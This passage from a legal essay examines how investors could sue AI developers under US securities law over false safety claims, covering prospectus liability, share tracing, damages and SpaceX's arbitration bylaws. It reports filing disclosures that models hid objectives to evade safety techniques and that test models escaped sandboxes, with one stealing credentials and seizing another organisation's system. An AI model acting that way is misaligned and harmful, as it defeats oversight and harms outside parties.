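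It's unclear what would count as a reasonable investigation of a safety claim. A bank can compare a sales figure with invoices, but few bankers could tell from a test log whether a model had been hiding its abilities. After *BarChris*, they probably can't just ask the head of safety whether the tests went well. They could ask for the logs behind every figure in the prospectus, interview the people who ran the tests without their managers present, and hire a specialist to look for gaps. A bank that might have to pay for a false claim has a reason to check it, so the law could improve safety claims before anyone sues, though only when a company sells shares.

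Outside evaluators could make this defence easier to prove. Section 11 also covers experts, such as accountants, who agree to be named as having prepared or certified part of the document. Directors and banks don't have to investigate that part themselves, and aren't liable for it if they had no reasonable ground to doubt it. A developer could ask an evaluator such as METR to certify its test results on these terms. The evaluator would then be liable for any error it should have caught, which would be a large risk for a small nonprofit in a $90 billion offering.

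### Section 12(a)(2) and the rules that favour investors

Section 12(a)(2) lets buyers sue whoever sold them shares by means of a misleading prospectus. It also covers misleading oral statements made during the offering, which could include what a chief executive says at a presentation to fund managers about how the company tests its models. The seller has a defence if it did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. A buyer who still owns the shares can return them and recover what she paid, with interest. If she has sold them, she can claim damages.

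The Supreme Court limited this provision to public offerings in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private placement, a sale to selected investors outside the public offering, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Those investors cannot sue under this provision or under Section 11, which covers only registered shares.

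Promises are riskier in an IPO prospectus than elsewhere. The PSLRA's protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to IPOs, so a company that writes "we will test every model before release" has to rely on an older judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can protect it from liability for a forecast. Investors also don't usually need to show that they relied on the prospectus, so they don't need the fraud-on-the-market presumption, and the company can't defeat class certification by showing that the statement had no effect on the share price.

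Investors can lose some of these advantages through bad drafting. If a Section 11 claim is based on allegations of fraud, several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, require plaintiffs to describe the falsehood in the detail expected of a fraud case. Lawyers bringing both fraud and Section 11 claims can reduce this risk by keeping them separate and alleging in the Section 11 part only that the document was wrong.

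The deadline is also short. Investors must sue within one year of when they discovered the error, or should have, and within three years of the offering. A former employee who came forward in 2030 with proof that Anthropic's prospectus was false would be too late to help anyone under Section 11.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic uses safety to explain its unusual structure. It says that being a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, is consistent with its commitment to safety. Courts are unlikely to let investors sue over such a general commitment. The cover also says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board, which is a factual claim that could be shown to be false. Mowshowitz (2026),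 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But investors who thought the trust had the final word would have some difficulty suing, because the same page describes the founders' voting power.

Anthropic's warnings about testing are franker than a typical slogan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result." Claude also does a growing share of the company's research, including on safety, and Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

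ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. The company also wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. These statements describe what has already happened, so they avoid the fault the Ninth Circuit found in warnings that present an existing problem as a possibility.

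Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, gives the fullest account of the incidents in the filing. Four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. While working on a task it could not complete, an early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic wrote that it had notified everyone affected, suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

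Almazora calls these failures "previously undisclosed", but in July and September Anthropic had published accounts of what appear to be the same break-ins. According to Almazora, the prospectus attributes the breakouts to the mistaken internet connection. The September assessment also put some of the blame on the models. If the final prospectus mentioned only the connection error, investors could argue that this was a half-truth that made the problem sound easier to fix than it was. Anthropic would reply that anyone could read the September assessment.

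In this part of the filing, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. That statement is a better target for a lawsuit than any of the warnings. If an engineer had found such evidence in a transcript and never told her manager, investors could probably sue under Section 11 but not under Rule 10b-5.

The filing also mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent a demand that month for information on product safety and security, among other things. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against model theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also warned that safety measures may slow its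 progress against competitors. These disclosures warn investors of a risk, but they also present Anthropic as willing to delay training for security. If the real reason for the delay had been a shortage of chips, Anthropic's explanation would be false.

### Candour or cover

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, some 30 per cent of the filing, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. At 240 words a minute, an investor would need nearly five hours to read it. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company have raised this concern.

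Some people see this as a new kind of honesty, because the law makes a developer put in writing what it really thinks could go wrong. Before the filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had had little to lose by talking about existential risk, since doing so helped it stand out from its rivals. In a prospectus, by contrast, the company can be held liable for what it tells potential investors about risk.

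Others think the warnings mainly protect the company, because they don't commit Anthropic to anything. It can tell investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline and then do nothing about it. If a model later causes a disaster, Anthropic's lawyers can point out that the filing mentioned the possibility. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic even lists its own public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation."

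The length of the risk section is weak evidence for the first view. A company can be liable for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for including too many, so its lawyers have good reason to add more. Almazora notes that the risk section in the public filing was longer than in a confidential version that Reuters had seen. Anthropic may have become more open, or its lawyers may have used the extra few weeks to add more risks.

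The specific facts are better evidence of candour because they could turn out to be false. A general warning that models may behave unpredictably would have protected Anthropic fairly well, but it also disclosed how long the break-in sessions lasted and what one model did with a stolen password. Each such detail gives investors something to check. No warning can protect a company that falsely states that a test took place.

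Unlike critics who find the warnings excessive, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. "Concerns have been raised" leaves open whether the company shares them. That wording is hard to sue over, because investors would have to show that the company's own view was much darker and that the sentence as a whole misled people about a fact. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, so investors could hardly claim that he hid his fears from them.

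### Tracing a share to the offering

Section 11 lets anyone who acquired "such security" sue, and for decades courts have read that phrase to mean a share issued under the misleading registration statement. Someone who buys shares on the exchange can sue only if she can trace them to the offering.

The workplace messaging company Slack tested this rule when it went public in 2019 by letting existing shareholders sell on the exchange, without a conventional IPO. About 118 million of the shares available that day were registered and about 165 million were not, because the law exempts many private holders from registration when they resell. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares on the first day and 220,000 more later. When the price fell, he sued over the registration statement, although he couldn't show whether his shares were registered. The lower courts let him continue, partly because otherwise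 hardly anyone could sue over a listing like this.

In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the Ninth Circuit and held that investors can sue under Section 11 only over registered shares. It sent the Section 12(a)(2) claim back to the Ninth Circuit, which applied the same requirement in 2025 and ended the case.

Tracing is hard because shares have no serial numbers that an investor can look up. A central depository holds nearly all of them in one pool, and a broker's customer owns a claim on part of the pool. Once unregistered shares enter it, nobody can tell which kind a buyer received. Statistical evidence doesn't help much; in *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), for example, the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim of an investor who had bought when 99.85 per cent of the pool came from the offering. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against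 the metals company Century Aluminum because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that their shares came from the new offering rather than the older stock.

In a conventional IPO, this problem usually takes months to appear because the banks make employees and early investors agree not to sell their shares for a period, often 180 days. Until this lock-up ends, nearly every share on the exchange comes from the offering. Anthropic's lock-up was looser. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), non-founder directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. More shares become eligible for sale every few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the shares with later dates as restricted stock, meaning the holders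 got them privately rather than through a registered sale.

The offering itself came to 1.127 billion shares, because the banks used their option to buy 147 million on top of the original 980 million. If the insiders' shares were not part of the registered offering, as is normal, and if everyone who could sell did so, the pool would change like this:

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell | Total pool | Part of the pool from the offering |
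|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 78% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 65% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 55% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 47% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 41% |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 25% |

Many holders will keep their shares, so the true percentages from the offering should be higher. But a buyer has to show where her own shares came from, and she may be unable to do that even on the first morning. Under the reasoning in *Krim*, she would lose even if she had bought 100 shares at random from a pool that was 78 per cent registered, although at least one of them would almost certainly have come from the offering.

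The safest plaintiffs are therefore the people who bought directly from the banks at $83. A fund that received shares this way and kept them has the paperwork to prove it. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, so many of the original buyers may have sold immediately at a profit. Those who did have no losses to claim, and the people who bought from them may be unable to trace the shares. As a result, investors who cannot sue over the offering could end up holding a large part of it.

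Anthropic may have released the employees' shares early only because employees wanted to sell, but few steps would do more to limit a company's liability for its prospectus than letting unregistered shares trade from the first day. Congress could close this gap by requiring brokers to track registered shares, or by letting investors recover in proportion to the registered part of the pool.

### What the formula gives

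Section 11 sets an investor's damages at what she paid for her shares, up to the offer price, minus their value on the day she sues. If she sold them before suing, the sale price replaces that value. If she sells them during the suit for more than they were worth when she filed it, her damages are lower.

Suppose the truth about a false safety claim comes out and Anthropic's shares are at $70 when investors sue. Someone who bought at $83 and kept her shares could claim at most $13 each. That comes to about $12.7 billion on the original 980 million shares and about $14.7 billion on the final 1.127 billion. These totals assume that every share still belongs to somebody who can trace it to the IPO.

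| Investor | Most she could claim per share |
|---|---|
| Paid $83 in the offering and still holds | $13 |
| Paid $83 in the offering and sold at $80 before the suit | $3 |
| Paid $111.50 when trading opened and still holds | $13, if she can trace her shares |
| Paid $75 on the exchange and still holds | $5, if she can trace her shares |
| Paid $83 in the offering and sold at $97 | Nothing |

An investor who paid the first-day opening price of $111.50 has lost $41.50 a share and can recover less than a third of that loss. To recover the rest, she would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove that someone at Anthropic knew the safety statements were false.

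Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week of listing and then recovered. By 4 December, Fortune reported, they stood about 45 per cent above the offer price, at roughly $120. At that price, an investor who still holds her shares has no damages under Section 11, however false the prospectus might be. The shares would have to fall by 31 per cent before she could claim any. Getting her money back under Section 12(a)(2) would leave her worse off, since she would be exchanging a $120 share for $83 and some interest.

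She could argue that the formula refers to the "value" of the shares rather than their price, and that a share is worth less than its price while investors still believe a lie. The federal appeals court in New York accepted in 1995 that value and price can differ. But judges normally start from the market price when a share trades as heavily as Anthropic's, and few would award damages to someone who could immediately sell at a 45 per cent profit.

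### Proving that something else caused the fall

The damages formula includes the share price's whole fall below the offer price, except any part that the defendants prove had other causes. When the cause is unclear, the company therefore bears the loss, whereas under Rule 10b-5 the investors do.

The second day of trading shows what a company would try to prove. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on Thursday 19 November, 17 per cent above the offer price, and fell about 9 per cent to $88.30 on Friday. Nobody could have claimed damages for that fall under Section 11, because $88.30 is still above the offer price of $83. But suppose the same percentage fall had taken the shares from $83 to about $75.50, on a day when a newspaper also reported that a test described in the prospectus had never taken place.

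Anthropic's lawyers would first point to falls in other companies' shares. Dina reports that SoftBank fell 14.5 per cent that Friday, Taiwan's market dropped 6.7 per cent with the chip maker TSMC down about 6 per cent, and an index of Asian and Pacific shares lost 3.3 per cent. A missing safety test at Anthropic would be unlikely to explain all of those falls. The lawyers would then list the other news. Investors had been worrying for weeks about Nvidia, whose chief executive had just left, and about whether the midterm elections would make data centres harder to build. Apple was also planning an AI agent. Another possible cause, according to MarketWatch, is that too many Anthropic shares were for sale.

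The investors' lawyers would point out that the result depends on which companies the expert picks for comparison. Anthropic did rather well compared with SoftBank, and the newspaper story seems not to have lowered its share price. But compared with the regional index, about 6 percentage points of the fall remain unexplained, or around $5 a share, which comes to more than $5 billion across 1.127 billion shares. An event study would normally settle the matter, but on that Friday the expert would have had only one day of past trading to work from. The missing data would hurt the company most, because it has the burden of proof.

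Anthropic would have a much stronger defense against damages for any fall before the newspaper story. In *Akerman v. Oryx Communications* (1987), a case about a prospectus with overstated earnings, the federal appeals court in New York held that investors could not recover for a decline before Oryx disclosed the error. If Anthropic's shares slid to $73 because of a general sell-off and then dropped to $70 when the truth came out, the company could probably cut damages from $13 a share to $3. The maximum for the whole offering would then be about $3.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion.

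## Checking whether the company has barred class actions

All of these sums depend on investors being able to sue together. Shareholders of SpaceX, Grok's owner, may not be able to, because the company's bylaws contain a class waiver, under which shareholders give up the right to sue as a group. Anyone planning a suit over a false safety claim should read the developer's charter and bylaws before paying for anything else.

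### How the SEC dropped its objection

A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. By default this happens 20 days after filing, but companies usually postpone it and ask the SEC to set the date, so that they can sell when the market is favourable. For years the SEC's staff used these requests to block mandatory arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator, normally one claimant at a time. The private equity firm Carlyle removed such a clause from its offering documents in 2012, and Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer Investor Arbitration Clauses* reports that the SEC's comments later led other companies to do the same.

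The SEC changed its policy on mandatory arbitration clauses on 17 September 2025, by a vote of 3 to 1 according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements With Issuer-Investor* (2025). Under the new policy, set out in the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration* (2025), the staff check only that the company has described its arbitration clause adequately. The same reasoning covers listed companies that amend their bylaws, so a developer could add a clause years after investors bought its shares.

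The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", but the securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 void any provision that binds an investor "to waive compliance" with them. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that an investor who gave up her right to go to court was waiving compliance with the 1933 Act. It reversed itself in two cases, in 1987 and 1989. Under these later rulings, a company can't escape its duty to tell investors the truth, but it can ask them to enforce that duty outside court.

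The Court addressed the problem of cost in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013). A group of merchants had accused American Express of abusing its market power. Each would have had to spend at least several hundred thousand dollars on expert evidence to recover $38,549 at most. The Court still enforced the class waiver in their arbitration agreement, because the antitrust laws do not guarantee "an affordable procedural path" for every claim. The SEC thinks the securities laws do not guarantee one either.

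The SEC's argument has some gaps. The 1987 and 1989 cases were disputes between brokers and their customers, arbitrated under rules that the SEC supervised. In the 1987 case, the SEC told the Supreme Court that arbitration outside its supervision would need a separate analysis. It now believes that later decisions have made supervision irrelevant. It also reasons that Congress can't have meant to guarantee class actions, because both securities Acts are older than the modern class action. But Congress later wrote detailed rules for securities class actions in the PSLRA, including how a judge picks the lead investor. Those rules don't create a right to sue as a class, though Congress clearly expected investors to bring class actions.

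The SEC's better argument is based on a 2010 law. Congress let the agency restrict arbitration clauses between brokers and their customers, but gave it no similar power over clauses between companies and their shareholders.

It is also unclear whether shareholders have consented to arbitration, since someone who buys shares on an exchange signs nothing and may never see the bylaws. The SEC notes that courts have enforced unsigned arbitration agreements, and says state law determines whether bylaws count as an agreement. It declined to say whether such clauses are good for investors. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) expects more litigation over the ban on waivers. The company would probably have the better chance of winning, given how often the Supreme Court has enforced arbitration agreements since 2011.

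### Where SpaceX's shareholders have to go

Published accounts disagree about what SpaceX's bylaws do. The Texas Lawbook and The National Law Review report that all federal securities claims go to arbitration. According to Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes and What Florida Businesses*, disputes over how the company is run go first to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024.

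The bylaws send nearly every dispute between shareholders and the company to the Business Court's Houston division, including actions based on "state or federal securities or trade regulation laws". Arbitration applies only after a court has decided, in a judgment that can't be appealed, that the Business Court can't take the dispute.

Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act, such as those under Rule 10b-5, so the Business Court would have to dismiss them and they would then go to arbitration. State courts can hear claims under the 1933 Act, so a Section 11 suit stays in the Business Court rather than going to arbitration. Accounts that mention only arbitration are therefore right about where fraud claims end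 up but wrong about Section 11. They also omit that, unless SpaceX agrees to skip the court step, an investor may have to lose in court and wait for any appeals to finish before her arbitration can start.

| Claim | Where the bylaws send it | What supports the class waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 (a false system card, for example) | Business Court, then arbitration | The bylaws and the Federal Arbitration Act |
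| Section 11 (a false prospectus) | Business Court | The bylaws alone |

In both places shareholders may sue only as individuals or on the company's behalf. They can't combine their cases, although SpaceX can ask to combine them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) notes that class waivers normally exist only as part of an arbitration agreement. Few courts have considered a waiver that stands alone, and those have disagreed. Manesh thinks the waiver is weaker in the Business Court, because the Arbitration Act doesn't protect it there from the securities laws' ban on waivers or from ordinary objections to unfair contracts. So a group suit over SpaceX's prospectus would have a better chance than one over a system card, but developers make most of their detailed safety claims in system cards.

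If a court refuses to enforce the arbitration section, the claims go to the federal court in Houston. Whether investors could then sue as a class might depend on how much of the section the judge struck out. The class-action waiver for these claims is inside the arbitration section, so striking out the whole section would remove it too. SpaceX also included a clause that asks courts to keep whatever parts they can.

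### The other terms

The bylaws define the company to include its subsidiaries, so they cover a suit over what the maker of Grok said about its tests. They also protect directors, officers, people who control the company, and the banks that sold the shares. But they apply to disputes with "shareholders", so someone who traded only SpaceX options or bonds could argue that she never accepted the bylaws. Gavril and Tsui note in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses for Federal Securities* that such investors can also bring federal securities claims.

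In the Business Court, shareholders give up their right to a jury simply by holding or buying shares. In either forum, the decision-maker must apply the PSLRA's limits on pleading and discovery, even though shareholders can no longer bring the class actions that Congress wrote those limits for.

Arbitration would follow the fast-track rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that administers private disputes. One arbitrator would hear claims of up to $5 million, and three would hear larger ones. The arbitrators would have to apply Texas rules of evidence and give written reasons, and a court could overturn their award for an ordinary legal error. Manesh calls the provision for court review a gamble, because Texas law lets parties agree to it but the Federal Arbitration Act does not, and it is not settled which law would apply.

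This arbitration procedure resembles a court case in almost every way, except that it is private and doesn't allow group claims. Anyone who asks a court to confirm or overturn an award must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows. In an ordinary class action, other investors, journalists and regulators can usually read the complaint and the judge's rulings. If an arbitrator found that a developer had invented a test result, people outside the case might never learn about the finding.

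SpaceX also limited derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. These suits could be another way to challenge managers who ignored safety warnings, but only holders of at least 3 per cent of the shares can bring them. At the IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion, that stake is worth about $53 billion.

### What one investor could recover

In the earlier example of the missing safety tests, an investor who had paid $100 a share could recover at most $3 a share, or $300 on 100 shares.

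Suppose her lawyer works for 100 hours at $500 an hour and an economist charges $100,000 for an event study, both modest figures for a securities fraud case. She would spend $150,000, or $500 for every dollar she could win, and under the usual American rule she would not get her costs back even if she won. Even if she were certain to win, she would need 50,000 shares, worth $5 million when she bought them, to break even. With an even chance of winning, she would need $10 million worth.

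SpaceX's bylaws make this slightly easier at first, because the company normally pays the fees of the ICC and the arbitrators. But if more than three shareholders bring claims over similar conduct within three years, each has to share those fees with the company. A shareholder gets her part back only if she wins on every claim. If the arbitrators decide her claim was frivolous, she has to pay SpaceX's legal costs, which could be thousands of times what she hoped to recover.

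The class action in the example settled for $45 million, or 15 cents a share. The shareholder would have received $15 for her 100 shares, less lawyers' fees, by filling in a form. The waiver costs her very little, but it would save the company $45 million if every other shareholder were in her position.

Large funds may still find arbitration worthwhile. If funds that held a third of the 300 million affected shares each went to arbitration with an even chance of winning $3 a share, the company could expect to pay $150 million, more than three times the class settlement. A fund with ten million shares would have $30 million at stake, so Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* seems to go too far in arguing that even large shareholders would face prohibitive costs.

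Laura Posner, a lawyer for investors, takes nearly the opposite view in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026). She expects funds will have to arbitrate because of their duties to their own members, and doubts SpaceX wants Elon Musk to testify in hundreds of separate cases. The bylaws partly prevent this, because once there are more than three similar claims, only the first goes ahead, and the rest wait until it is finally resolved and the parties have tried to negotiate. The result of the first case doesn't bind anyone else, so SpaceX can't settle with all its shareholders at once, as it could in a class action. Still, hearing the cases one at a time would put much less pressure on the company than facing hundreds at once.

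### Whether a Delaware company could do the same

SpaceX left Delaware and became a Texas corporation before it adopted these terms. In 2025, Texas had made itself more attractive to managers with a law that lets listed companies set the 3 per cent threshold for derivative suits. Tesla (2025) amended its bylaws that May, adding a jury waiver for disputes about its internal affairs. Zion Oil & Gas, a small energy explorer also from Texas, was the first company to require arbitration of securities claims after the SEC's change.

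Most listed companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware amended its law shortly before the SEC acted. Since 1 August 2025, section 115(c) of its corporate statute has let a company choose where shareholders bring claims that relate to its business, even claims that are not about its internal governance. But the company must leave them "at least 1 court in this State" that can hear the claim. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* concludes that this effectively rules out mandatory arbitration, since an arbitrator is not a court. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has read it the same way.

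Gavril and Tsui, who defend companies at the law firm Freshfields, disagree because the amendment doesn't mention arbitration and covers only people acting "in their capacity as stockholders". In their view, an investor who sues for securities fraud isn't acting as a stockholder, because she can sue even after selling all her shares. This creates a problem for the clauses they defend, because bylaws bind people as shareholders. If a defrauded investor isn't suing as a shareholder, it is hard to see why a bylaw should decide where she sues.

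Their stronger argument is that the Federal Arbitration Act would override a Delaware ban. The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down state laws that forbid the arbitration of a particular kind of claim, and it is suspicious of rules that get the same result indirectly. Delaware could reply that states have always decided what a corporation's bylaws may contain, and that a clause state law doesn't permit is not an agreement courts can enforce under the Act. The SEC took no position on this, and a company that wanted certainty would find it easier to reincorporate in Texas than to be the first to test the question in court.

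Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, explains on the cover of its prospectus who elects its directors but does not mention where shareholders may sue. Companies normally put such terms in the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws and summarise them in the prospectus's description of the shares, so an investor's lawyer should start there. A class waiver would be surprising because it would invite a dispute over section 115(c). Freshfields is one of the two outside law firms listed on the cover, but Gavril and Tsui are not among the lawyers named, and the listing is not evidence that Anthropic followed their theory.

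A Delaware company is more likely to have a federal forum clause, which requires investors to bring claims under the 1933 Act in federal court but still lets them sue as a class. The D&O Diary traces the popularity of these clauses to the Supreme Court's *Cyan* decision, which confirmed that investors could also bring such claims in state court. Companies then faced the same case in both state and federal court. The Delaware Supreme Court approved the clauses in 2020. *Using Federal Forum Provisions to Nix State Securities Cases* (Ehrlich, Soloway and Sinnreich, 2025) reports that a California appeals court enforced the electric-vehicle maker Rivian's clause in April 2025 and let its underwriters rely on it too.

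### The case for and against these clauses

Supporters of class waivers mainly object to the pressure on companies to settle weak class actions. Gavril and Tsui call such settlements "extortionate" and think companies would contest individual claims on their merits. But the arithmetic above suggests that small investors would rarely bring individual claims. A class waiver also blocks strong class actions, such as one over an invented test result, along with weak ones, such as one over a slogan.

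Companies may not benefit from barring class actions. In *Rare Securities Fraud Jury Verdicts Test High Stakes Strategy*, Manesh says that arbitration "would probably be worse for corporate defendants" than class actions, which screen out weak claims early and let a company settle with the whole class. SpaceX kept the early screening by writing the PSLRA's limits into its bylaws, but it has no substitute for a class-wide settlement. The D&O Diary predicts that liability insurers will welcome familiar forum clauses but be wary of untested ones, which may only move the litigation elsewhere.

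On 13 May 2026, CalPERS (the California public employees' pension fund) and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City objected in a letter to six features of SpaceX's plans. One was mandatory arbitration, according to The Texas Lawbook. The others were permanent shares with extra votes, restrictions on removing Musk, the exemptions that stock exchanges allow a company with one controlling shareholder, the Texas limits on derivative suits, and Musk's combined roles as chief executive, chief technology officer and chair.

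Shareholders who can't sue together can usually still vote against the directors, but Musk controls the vote at SpaceX. That combination makes the officials' complaint persuasive. Pension funds of this size could afford to arbitrate alone, so the officials were objecting to more than their own costs. SpaceX still raised $75 billion the following month, in what was then the largest IPO ever, so the clause seems to have deterred few buyers.

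Critics also worry that companies will lie more if fewer people can sue them. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* notes that securities class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million. Labaton earns its fees from such suits, and the amount recovered doesn't measure how much fraud was prevented. Even so, the gap is large. Bylaws can't stop the SEC from suing, but it would have to do far more to replace the class actions lost if class waivers became common.

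SpaceX's shares had fallen below their offer price by July 2026, so some buyers could claim damages under Section 11 if they found an error in the prospectus. Lawyers told Law360 that someone would certainly challenge the bylaws. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on them.

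## What remains when the developer is not listed

OpenAI doesn't need a class waiver for now, because its shares don't trade on an exchange and most of what makes a securities class action possible depends on exchange trading.

A developer that is not listed is still subject to securities law. Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act, the basis for Rule 10b-5, covers securities registered on an exchange and "any security not so registered". In *Landreth Timber v. Landreth* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the securities Acts to the sale of an entire family sawmill because the buyers had acquired its stock. Someone who buys shares from OpenAI after reading a false system card has the same claim as someone who buys Alphabet's shares on the Nasdaq, and must prove the same six elements, but she will struggle to sue on behalf of anyone else.

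### What a class action loses without a stock market

Listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports. A private company with more than $10 million in assets has to file them only if it has at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's wealth, income or expertise tests for "accredited" investors. Companies can easily stay below these limits because employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count, and a partnership normally counts as one shareholder however many people have put money into it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web, but still doesn't publish quarterly accounts.

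The missing reports matter less for safety claims than for revenue claims, since OpenAI publishes system cards anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", and gave how it measures revenue as an example. Investors can sue a company for lying to them about following such voluntary practices, but not for abandoning them.

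The bigger loss is the presumption of reliance, which requires an efficient market. Without it, a judge is unlikely to certify a class, because one fund's partners may have read the system card closely while another fund invested only because a rival had. There may also be too few investors, because Rule 23 requires a class so large that naming every member as a plaintiff would be impractical, and courts usually want about forty members.

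Large investors need class actions less because they negotiate their own contracts. A fund could ask OpenAI to promise in writing that it ran every test listed in its latest system card. If the promise was false, the fund could sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone lied. But a contract can also weaken a fraud claim. In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York threw out a buyer's fraud claim because the buyer had agreed that it was relying only on the promises in the contract. If OpenAI's investors signed different terms, a court would have one more reason not to treat them as a class.

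Investors in unlisted developers increasingly include people other than a few professionals who can look after themselves. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a *Financial Times* report in which a financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to join OpenAI's latest round. Such clients are evidently among the potential buyers, and they have much less power than a venture fund to demand test logs. Even a venture fund with a board seat may know very little about a developer's tests, however well it knows the finances.

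### Proving a loss without a daily price

An investor who can prove reliance must still show that the falsehood cost her money. In the Ninth Circuit case *LifeVoxel Virginia SPV, LLC v. LifeVoxel.AI, Inc* (2026), investors had put money into a private company through SAFEs, or simple agreements for future equity. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and gets shares later, typically when the company raises more money or is sold. The trial judge thought these investors could show a loss only if it had become impossible for them to get shares.

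The appeals court said this demanded too much. Investors need to show only that their investment lost value and that the false statements were a substantial cause, even if there is no market price for measuring the loss. But the court upheld the dismissal because the investors had also blamed the company's troubles on poor management and had not separated that from the alleged fraud. They may now try again. The decision is not binding precedent, and the judges acknowledged that the burden could be "steep".

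In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By 1 December, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

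Suppose a former employee had revealed in October that OpenAI invented a test result. OpenAI's asking valuation fell by $150 billion, or about 11 per cent, that autumn. But investors were also worried about how much cash the company needs, and Anthropic had just gone public at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected. An event study needs a long series of daily prices, but the expert would have only two asking prices, two months apart.

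Many of OpenAI's investors wouldn't have a loss to prove in any case. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion in June. Someone who bought at that level would have a paper gain of about 47 per cent at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, ignoring any new shares that diluted her stake. If a false safety claim had made her pay 5 per cent too much, she would still have no loss under *Dura* until the truth came out and reduced the value of her shares. She could instead ask a court to cancel the purchase, but she would have to return the shares and give up that gain.

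Suing could also do her more harm than the lie did. On an investment of $1 billion, a 5 per cent overpayment is $50 million. Her stake is now worth $1.47 billion, so a lawsuit that frightened other investors and reduced the valuation by 5 per cent would cost her about $73 million. OpenAI might also not invite her to buy in the next round.

### A presumption for things left unsaid

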